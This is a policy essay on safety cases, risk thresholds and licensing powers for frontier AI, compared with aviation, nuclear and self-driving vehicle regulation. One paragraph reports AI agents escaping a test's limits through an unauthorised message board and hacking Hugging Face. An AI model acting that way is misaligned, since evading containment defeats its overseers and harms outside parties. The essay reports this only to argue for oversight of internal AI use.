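The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even competent and honest people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence that doesn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. For example, an engineer trying to show that the Nimrod was safe might point to its 30 years of flying, while one trying to work out how it could catch fire would look for places where fuel could meet a hot surface.

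*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Few of those who disagree with her deny that confirmation bias exists in safety cases; they disagree mostly about what to do about it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

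Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE, replied to Leveson in a review named after her paper. He argues that a regulator's job is to challenge the safety case, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. He points out that detailed rules also rest on an unproven claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Wilkinson also objects to Leveson's unsourced statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. But the North Sea figures he cites in reply start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't settle the question either. His better evidence is a 2003 research review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had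 examined their operations so systematically.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, also supports safety cases. To counter confirmation bias, he proposes using many reviewers with different points of view and searching deliberately for defeaters. However, he worries that few people apart from the authors and the regulator will review a safety case written for one system, whereas a published standard gets much wider scrutiny.

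Leveson (2014), writing on an engineers' mailing list, defended requiring companies to follow a set process. She argued that a company under such a requirement does not choose which information to give the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. Civil aviation has relied on such processes for decades.

### Rules and numbers in civil aviation

Airliner manufacturers must satisfy detailed regulations and usually follow published guidelines to show compliance. The software guideline, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including checking that the software's requirements match those of the system it controls. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, although some incidents resulted from mistakes in the requirements.

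Aviation also has a tolerance threshold. A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This figure applies separately to each type of failure. Regulators derived it from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

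1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from long experience. They have no comparable rates for mistakes in software design, which is one reason for DO-178C's objectives. Regulators also impose a fixed requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

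The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, count against Leveson's confidence in required processes. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic, and the strictest requirements did not apply. The process required Boeing to rate the hazard's severity, but the rating depended on its engineers' judgement.

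Rules based on past experience may also fit new technology badly. Rushby recommends a compromise in which a profession writes and scrutinises template safety cases, and companies adapt them to their own systems.

### Permits for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles rely on AI to interpret their surroundings, and some regulators already require a safety case before these vehicles can go into service. California adopted its latest rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing in some provisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Manufacturers must test their vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

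California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to describe their safety case and the evidence behind it. The description must cover cybersecurity, AI safety, how the company runs its service, what happens when a part fails, and situations the vehicle might misjudge even when every part is working. The department may consult outside experts when reviewing the material.

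The manufacturer must also identify the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, and certify that the vehicle cannot operate autonomously outside that domain. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, including a change to the days of operation. For most light vehicles, the manufacturer must then update the safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles.

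Testing over these distances can expose common faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so vehicles of average safety would cause about 0.001 deaths in 100,000 miles of testing. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its vehicles were no deadlier than average. Its safety case therefore also has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and records of minor collisions.

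California can restrict where a company's vehicles go, how fast they travel and how many operate, and it can suspend the company's permits. In October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Britain is setting up a national scheme for self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. They must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the details of applications to later regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilots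 of driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules national authorities use to approve fully automated vehicles, and originally covered only those made in small numbers. A manufacturer must explain how it has made the driving system safe. The authority then audits that explanation and the company's safety management, and tests the vehicle. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles, but a manufacturer may justify a different measure. Aviation's allowance for all catastrophic system failures combined is also one per 10 million hours, although a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

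UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It lists many topics that companies must consider, which reduces the chance of overlooking a hazard, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate. It also requires companies to keep checking their claims after release. For instance, if a safety case relies on a vehicle detecting cyclists, the company should measure how often it misses them on real roads.

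### What carries over to general-purpose AI

An AI regulator could adopt several of these arrangements with little change. Like HSE, it could refuse to accept a safety case until the developer had addressed objections from the regulator's reviewers. Like California, it could permit release in stages, perhaps starting with a few hundred vetted users, and require an updated safety case before the developer gave the model new tools or opened it to the public.

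*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that work on safety cases for frontier AI has so far borrowed too little from other industries. Established safety cases, like those for British reactors, follow a system from design to retirement, whereas the AI proposals mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. The paper compares this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and for which testing is only one part of the safety argument. For an AI model, starting the safety case earlier might mean changing its training to limit how much it can help someone build a biological weapon.

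Their advice is sensible, but AI developers will find it harder to follow than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can usually calculate how a thicker fan blade will affect an engine, but AI developers often have to train a model and test it to find out what a change in training does.

Vehicle permits also depend on limits to where a vehicle will operate. A company can design a taxi that will not drive itself outside one city, whereas a general-purpose model accepts requests on almost any subject. Its developer therefore cannot list in advance all the situations in which people will use it. Restricting access narrows the range, but a single permitted user can still give the model many kinds of tasks.

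Aviation regulators could set their threshold from accident records, and Britain can compare an automated vehicle with a good human driver. Regulators can make a similar comparison for some uses of AI, for example between a model that reads X-rays and a radiologist. But they have no comparable record of large-scale disasters caused with an AI model's help.

Deliberate misuse also makes past failure rates less useful. Unlike worn pumps or faulty sensors, attackers look for weaknesses in a safety system, and one who finds a way around a model's safeguards can publish it for others to use the same day.

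California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads, and a regulator could likewise order a developer to shut down a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical values needed to run it), other people will have copies that neither the developer nor the regulator can recall.

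## How an AI deployment licence would work and what legal powers it needs

A licensing scheme has to specify who estimates the risk, who checks the estimate, and what happens if the regulator and the developer disagree. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement, which they take from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper is mainly advice to developers, who had no regulator to answer to when it came out. Touzet and colleagues add a regulator that decides, at the end of the process, whether the system can be deployed.

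### The steps, from tolerance to decision

Suppose a company called Fenwick is planning a model, Fenwick-3, that it expects to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fenwick wants to sell access to the public through its website and keep the weights private. The main worry is that criminals will use the model to break into the computer systems of hospitals and other organisations and demand money.

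Before Fenwick applies, the state sets the tolerance threshold. Campos and colleagues think that, in principle, regulators should do this through democratic procedures. In American aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur. Where no regulator has set a threshold for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and write down their own, so that outsiders can see how much risk they accept.

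Fenwick then builds its risk model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because some safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a well-funded thief from copying the weights, take a long time to put in place. They also expect less commercial pressure then than just before release. Fenwick can start before the model is finished because developers can roughly predict its abilities from the computing power and data they plan to use.

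An engineer cannot measure a yearly risk during training, so Fenwick translates the threshold into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking exercises, and a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that get past it. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, once a model scores 60 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, its developer must protect it to a specified security standard, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

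Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. If Fenwick-3 turns out more capable than planned, Fenwick needs better safeguards, because it cannot change the tolerance. If it cannot make the safeguards good enough, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so a developer mostly has to adjust the model's capability.

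Fenwick measures the indicators repeatedly during training and after release. It also asks people inside and outside the company to look for dangers missing from the risk model. Campos and colleagues give an example that early modellers could have overlooked. An AI model that learned little about biological weapons in training may still become dangerous once users can give it long documents to read. If Fenwick found such a danger, it would have to revise the risk model and perhaps the safeguards.

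Independent experts audit the risk model. The regulator compares the resulting estimate with the threshold, then grants the licence, grants it with limits, or refuses it. Touzet and colleagues leave several questions open, including who should audit the risk model, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like those that set standards for nuclear power and aviation.

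### Two routes to a licence

The regulator could compare Fenwick's risk estimate directly with the threshold, or it could receive the estimate as evidence in a safety case.

Under direct comparison, Fenwick is responsible for producing a competent and honest estimate, and the regulator for concluding that a system below the threshold is safe enough to release. If attackers later cause a disaster by a path that nobody modelled, the public can reasonably ask the regulator why it accepted an incomplete list of paths.

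In a safety case, Fenwick itself has to argue that Fenwick-3 is safe enough. It can include evidence that doesn't fit neatly into the risk model, such as drills showing that its staff can close a suspicious account within minutes. The regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument but does not repair them. Fenwick remains responsible for the conclusion, as the operator of a British reactor is for its safety case.

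Comparing risk estimates directly with a threshold makes it easier to treat companies alike, provided they all estimate the same scenarios in the same units. However, the regulator needs enough skilled modellers to challenge the estimates, and developers will be tempted to do no more than meet the threshold. A safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose what the regulator sees. BAE Systems misused this freedom when it handed over the Nimrod safety case without disclosing how many hazards it had left unresolved.

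A regulator could combine the two by requiring an estimate in a standard form and a safety case that explains why anyone should trust the estimate. British nuclear regulation already works roughly like this. Whichever approach a country chose, its law would also need to state that a licence does not excuse the developer from liability. Otherwise Fenwick could answer a hospital's lawsuit by citing the regulator's approval.

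### Five legal powers

The procedure depends on the regulator having five powers: access, information, refusal, conditions and withdrawal.

Access means testing the model itself. For Fenwick-3, the regulator would want a version with the safeguards switched off as well as the one for sale, because a model that refuses to attack a hospital network may still be able to do it, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models before release. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), this cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or that a company will act if the institute judges a model less safe than the company does.

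The regulator also needs a right to information, including test results, incident records and the assumptions behind the risk model. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the committee, complained in a hearing with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). A company may have good reason to keep such details from the public, since attackers could use them, but that rarely justifies withholding them from a regulator.

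The power to refuse a licence keeps Fenwick-3 off the market until the regulator approves it. The law has to state what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer could get a licence by submitting more material than the staff can read in time.

The power to set licence conditions lets the regulator approve a narrower release than Fenwick asked for. The regulator might restrict the model to 200 vetted security companies for six months, or forbid Fenwick from connecting the model to tools that run attacks automatically. Without this power, the regulator could only allow a full release or none.

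Finally, the regulator needs the power to withdraw a licence, and to suspend it first if waiting would be dangerous. California took just over three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits after the accident in San Francisco. A similar delay could be too long if attackers were already sharing a way around an AI model's safeguards.

### What should require a licence

Public release is the easiest licensing trigger to define, because a regulator can see when a company starts selling access. It is also when the number of possible attackers rises sharply. Major changes after release would also need approval, as they do for automated vehicles in California. Otherwise a company could get a licence for a plain chatbot and then add dangerous tools without approval.

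A licence required only for public release would miss harm that starts inside the company. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A release-only licence would not have covered the test. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

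Companies also use their own models to build the next ones. Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was evidence that this is speeding up development. The institute believes, though with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

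Licensing internal use is difficult because Fenwick must run the model to collect the evidence for its application. The regulator could grant permission in stages, much as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does with hold points. Fenwick might run tests on isolated computers without permission, but need consent before giving the model access to the internet or letting it write the company's own software. Someone would still have to define where testing ends, because "internal use" covers both a researcher using the model for one afternoon and a thousand copies working all night.

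The campaign group ControlAI would start licensing earlier. Its proposed three-tier system for Britain would cover models above certain levels of computing power before, during and after development. This trigger is practical because a regulator can count computer chips before a model exists. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less of it.

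Releasing a model's weights should require a separate licence, even if the regulator has already approved the model for sale through a website. If Fenwick published the weights of Fenwick-3, the regulator could no longer withdraw the model, and users could remove its safeguards. The application would therefore have to cover what people might do with the model for as long as copies exist. The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British law. It also notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and a British licence could do little about models that anyone can download from abroad.

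### How existing laws compare

No current law combines all five powers, although the European Union comes closest.

| Instrument | Access | Information | Refusal | Conditions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if a serious concern arises | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | No | No |
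| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Yes | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary audits | Voluntary | No | No | No |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. It promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if the risks meet its criteria. This is close to the procedure Campos and colleagues describe, except that the company sets the risk tolerance and judges whether the risks are within it, and the criteria are mostly capability thresholds.

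The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. The Commission could therefore withdraw Fenwick-3 from sale in Europe, but Fenwick would not need permission to start selling it.

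California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a risk few other laws cover. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but cannot object to a framework for tolerating too much risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, predicts that California's choices in implementing the law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

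New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would not have been a licensing system either, because developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state would have taken legal action afterwards. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

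Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This requirement would provide the audit step that Touzet and colleagues want. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and the law creates no licence that could be withheld if the auditor finds a problem.

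The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for independent audits, but it isn't binding, so even a damning audit would give the government no power to stop a release.

Other countries have made little progress on such controls. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risk, limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. It used only public information, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep secret.

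### Proposals that would add some of the missing powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and identified ten gaps in British law. Most of them match a part of a licensing scheme:

| Gap in British law | Part of a licensing scheme |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Tolerance threshold |
| Statutory access to models | Access |
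| Independent verification of safety claims | Audit |
| Controls on training, containment and internal deployment | Internal-use trigger |
| Evidence of safety before release | Safety case |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Information |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Refusal, conditions and withdrawal |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Weights trigger |

The other two gaps are liability and protection for whistleblowers. The committee insists that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. Its five main approaches include targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention, but not licensing. A duty to prevent harm would not require developers to get permission, although a government could add a licence later.

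*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, borrows from the handling of nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories that study deadlier viruses need stronger containment. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and would review the safeguards while the models are still being developed.

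The examiners would have better access than regulators get under any of the laws above, but the proposal does not mention a power to refuse a release. Federal inspectors also work inside American nuclear plants, and operators listen to them partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. The hazard levels would work as capability thresholds with fixed requirements. Fenwick would know from them which safeguards to install, but not how much risk would remain afterwards.

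Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government stop a model but would make that power hard to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the bill's harm threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and says the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a separate provision that would override some state laws.

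This arrangement and a licence would treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose the risk from Fenwick-3 could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it. A licensing regulator could refuse, because Fenwick has not shown that the risk is low enough. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would probably lose in court because it could not show that the risk was high, let alone imminent, and Fenwick could release the model. Supporters of the bill's approach could reply that officials should need strong evidence to ban a useful product.

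American politicians also disagree about which level of government should hold these powers. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. ARI and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Licensing intensifies this dispute more than reporting rules do, because a company can send similar reports to several states, but a refusal in one large state could delay a release across the country.

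### The case against licensing, and the replies

Supporters of licensing argue that developers profit from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk, and that developers know far more about the model than outsiders do. A licence requires developers to share what they know before the model can harm anyone. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate said companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. Their demand for binding standards and compulsory audits rests on the same reasoning, though they did not ask for a licence by name.

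In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. A month later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed the idea in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing could not keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, because training becomes cheaper and the knowledge spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement. Governments would then need ever more intrusive controls on computers and research.

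This argument is strongest against a scheme meant to stop dangerous models from existing anywhere. A deployment licence has the smaller aim of controlling companies that sell openly and have offices and bank accounts, much as a pharmacy's licence controls what most people buy without stopping street dealers. It can also delay the spread of a new capability while hospitals repair their software. The delay is less useful the sooner somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

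Narayanan and Kapoor also object that safety is not a property of a model alone. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather strengthen defences such as email filters. Touzet and colleagues partly agree, since they want risk models to include attackers and targets. A licence can likewise take account of who may use the model and how. But if better email filters would prevent more fraud at less cost than a licensing agency, a government with limited money should pay for the filters first.

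*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on neither comparable past events nor a tested theory. A licence that depended on such a forecast would give legal force to a guess. Forecasts of attacks on hospitals have more to draw on, because such attacks already happen and some leave records. But the disagreement extends well beyond extinction. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disputes about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

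The two also warn that licensing would entrench large firms. Fenwick can spread the cost of a risk model and an audit over millions of customers, whereas a start-up may have only a few hundred. With fewer companies, a flaw in one model would also affect more of the economy. Regulators could exempt small developers, as California exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties. This protects competition, but a small company may still build a dangerous model, especially if it starts from weights that a larger one has published.

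Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, is worried about losing access to the newest models. He repeated this concern to the BBC on 6 December 2026 and said that a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials fear that creating a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. Six days earlier, Burnham had proposed four principles for AI, including independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the companies. The two positions are compatible only if the companies agree to verification.

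Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Past cases support both men. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after making changes. In 2024, Meta blamed uncertain regulation when it withheld its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the European Union, a much larger market than Britain. A company that wanted British customers might therefore accept a short review but stay away if it were slow or the rules were unclear.

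The risk to the institute's early access is harder to answer, because a company might let researchers test a model but object if a regulator could use the results against it. Parliament could keep the two bodies separate, though the regulator would then have to build its own expertise or rely on auditors. The institute's access is not secure without a law either, since companies grant it voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time.

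## Setting the acceptance criteria before anyone applies

Fenwick cannot decide how strong its safeguards must be until it knows how much risk the regulator will tolerate. The regulator therefore needs to publish its acceptance criteria, meaning the tolerance threshold and any fixed requirements, before Fenwick applies.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a threshold in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Besides values for X and Y, a threshold needs a clear definition of the harm and of the systems it covers. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This does not specify how severe the damage must be, so a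 short local power cut and a month-long national blackout would both count. It also does not specify whether the 10 per cent applies to each model or to all of them together. If ten companies each released a model that just met the limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

### The harm, the period and the baseline

Regulators usually measure harm in deaths or in money. Money suits cyberattacks because most of them kill nobody, but an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers can cause deaths by delaying urgent operations. A limit in dollars would leave out those deaths unless the regulator assigned them a dollar value. American agencies already do this when they write safety rules, and the Department of Transportation values each death prevented at about $13 million.

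Other harms fit neither unit well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as deception and discrimination, while others see serious difficulties in expressing them in terms of risk. A licensing regulator may do better to leave such harms to other laws than to put an arbitrary price on them.

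Most existing risk limits cover a year, which suits a power station that runs for decades at roughly constant risk. The danger from an AI model can change much faster. It may be greatest in the weeks after release, before hospitals have repaired the flaws the model can find, or it may grow as criminals learn to use the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model would have to stay within the yearly limit in every later year.

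A threshold for one model normally limits its uplift, the risk it adds to a baseline, so the result depends on which baseline is chosen. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They mention a similar rule in European transport, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Unlike most new trains, however, a new AI model is added to those already on sale rather than replacing one of them.

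Suppose criminals would cause $20 billion of damage a year without AI. One capable model raises the total to $24 billion, and three more equally capable models don't raise it further, because a criminal needs only one. If each of the four developers compares its model with a world that already contains the other three, each can truthfully report an uplift of zero, although together the models add $4 billion. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic of this kind, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

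A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example as the world without any model above a stated level of ability. The comparison then becomes more hypothetical every year, since nobody can observe what criminals in 2030 would do without such models. A fixed baseline can also lead the regulator to refuse a model when doing so prevents little harm. If four equivalent models are already on sale, criminals can use those even if a fifth is kept off the market.

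### One limit or a curve

A limit on expected damage treats a loss of $150 million every year the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $150 billion, because both average $150 million a year.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, a single person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. It cites the engineer Chauncey Starr, an early writer on acceptable risk, who observed that the two often conflict.

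To control societal risk, a regulator can use a frequency-number curve, which sets the highest acceptable frequency of events that kill *N* or more people, for every value of *N*. The slope matters as much as the starting point:

| Deaths in one event | Ten times deadlier, ten times rarer | Ten times deadlier, a hundred times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
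| 100 or more | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The Netherlands has used the steeper curve as a guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances. It reflects the view that one disaster with a thousand deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each. The same view arguably applies to cyberattacks, since the specialists who restore one hospital's computers cannot restore a thousand hospitals at once. However, a steeper curve requires developers to estimate the likelihood of much rarer events, which they know least about.

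### Whether benefits count

Hospitals could use Fenwick-3 to find and repair flaws in their own software. If it helped defenders prevent $2 billion of damage a year and helped criminals cause $1 billion, total damage would fall. A regulator that ignored the benefit might refuse a model that made most hospitals safer. But subtracting the benefit from the harm would encourage Fenwick to make optimistic claims about how much the model helps defenders, and would mean accepting harm to a small clinic with no security staff because a large bank had gained.

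Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta and Anthropic as examples of companies that weigh benefits in their own frameworks, and warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high, partly because some harms have no obvious price. Climate planners sometimes use robust decision-making instead, testing each option against many possible futures to find one that performs acceptably across them. Hardly anyone has tried this for decisions about frontier AI.

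A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to weigh benefits once, when it chooses the threshold, and leave them out of individual applications. It could still help defenders through licence conditions, for instance by letting hospital security teams use a model weeks before the public.

### Comparing risk directly or through capability

A regulator can compare each developer's risk estimate with the threshold. It can also use the threshold before anyone applies to work out how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, and then judge applications by capability. For example, officials might conclude from a risk model that a system able to solve more than half of a set of hacking exercises would exceed the threshold unless its developer restricted access. Fenwick would then have to run the exercises but would not have to estimate the damage.

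In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds more principled, because these refer to the harm people care about, but thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to base a release decision on. They expected risk thresholds to have a more direct role if the estimates improved. The direct comparison that Touzet and colleagues describe therefore goes further than Koessler and colleagues recommended.

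A capability limit still depends on an unreliable risk estimate, because somebody needs one to choose the test score. But they make the estimate months before release, when there is less pressure to reach a convenient answer and outsiders have time to criticise it. The score needs revising whenever attackers or defences change. A regulator can also leave a margin. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that developers report a capability well before it reaches the level at which they must stop. If the limit were half the hacking exercises, for instance, Fenwick might have to notify the regulator at a third.

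### The figures proposed so far

Few published figures specify an amount of harm, a likelihood and a period together.

| Proposal | Harm | Highest likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, illustration | At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million | A year |
| Campos and colleagues, illustration | Damage to critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 | A year |
| Wasil and colleagues, illustration | Major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 | Not stated |
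| xAI's safety framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "Imminent" risk | Not stated |

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each category of risk. Its examples range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They don't specify a time period, which makes a large difference. If 1 in 100,000 covers a whole century, it amounts to about 1 in 10 million a year. If it covers a single year, the risk over a century is about 1 in 1,000.

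The likelihoods also have little to do with the size of the harm. A cyberattack that threatens one country's security has the same limit as a loss of control that might cause human extinction. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll from extinction alone would be about 80,000 deaths. Wasil and colleagues stress that the figures are only illustrations, but a regulator who copied them would copy the inconsistency too.

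The xAI figure comes from Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The figure defines a catastrophic event but does not limit how likely one may be. The same is true of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in Anthropic's draft bill. A government could plainly act against a model that would probably kill 50 people next month, but the bill's figure does not settle whether it could act against one with a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If the deaths and money in each pair are equivalent, xAI's figure implies $10 million per life and the bill's implies $20 million.

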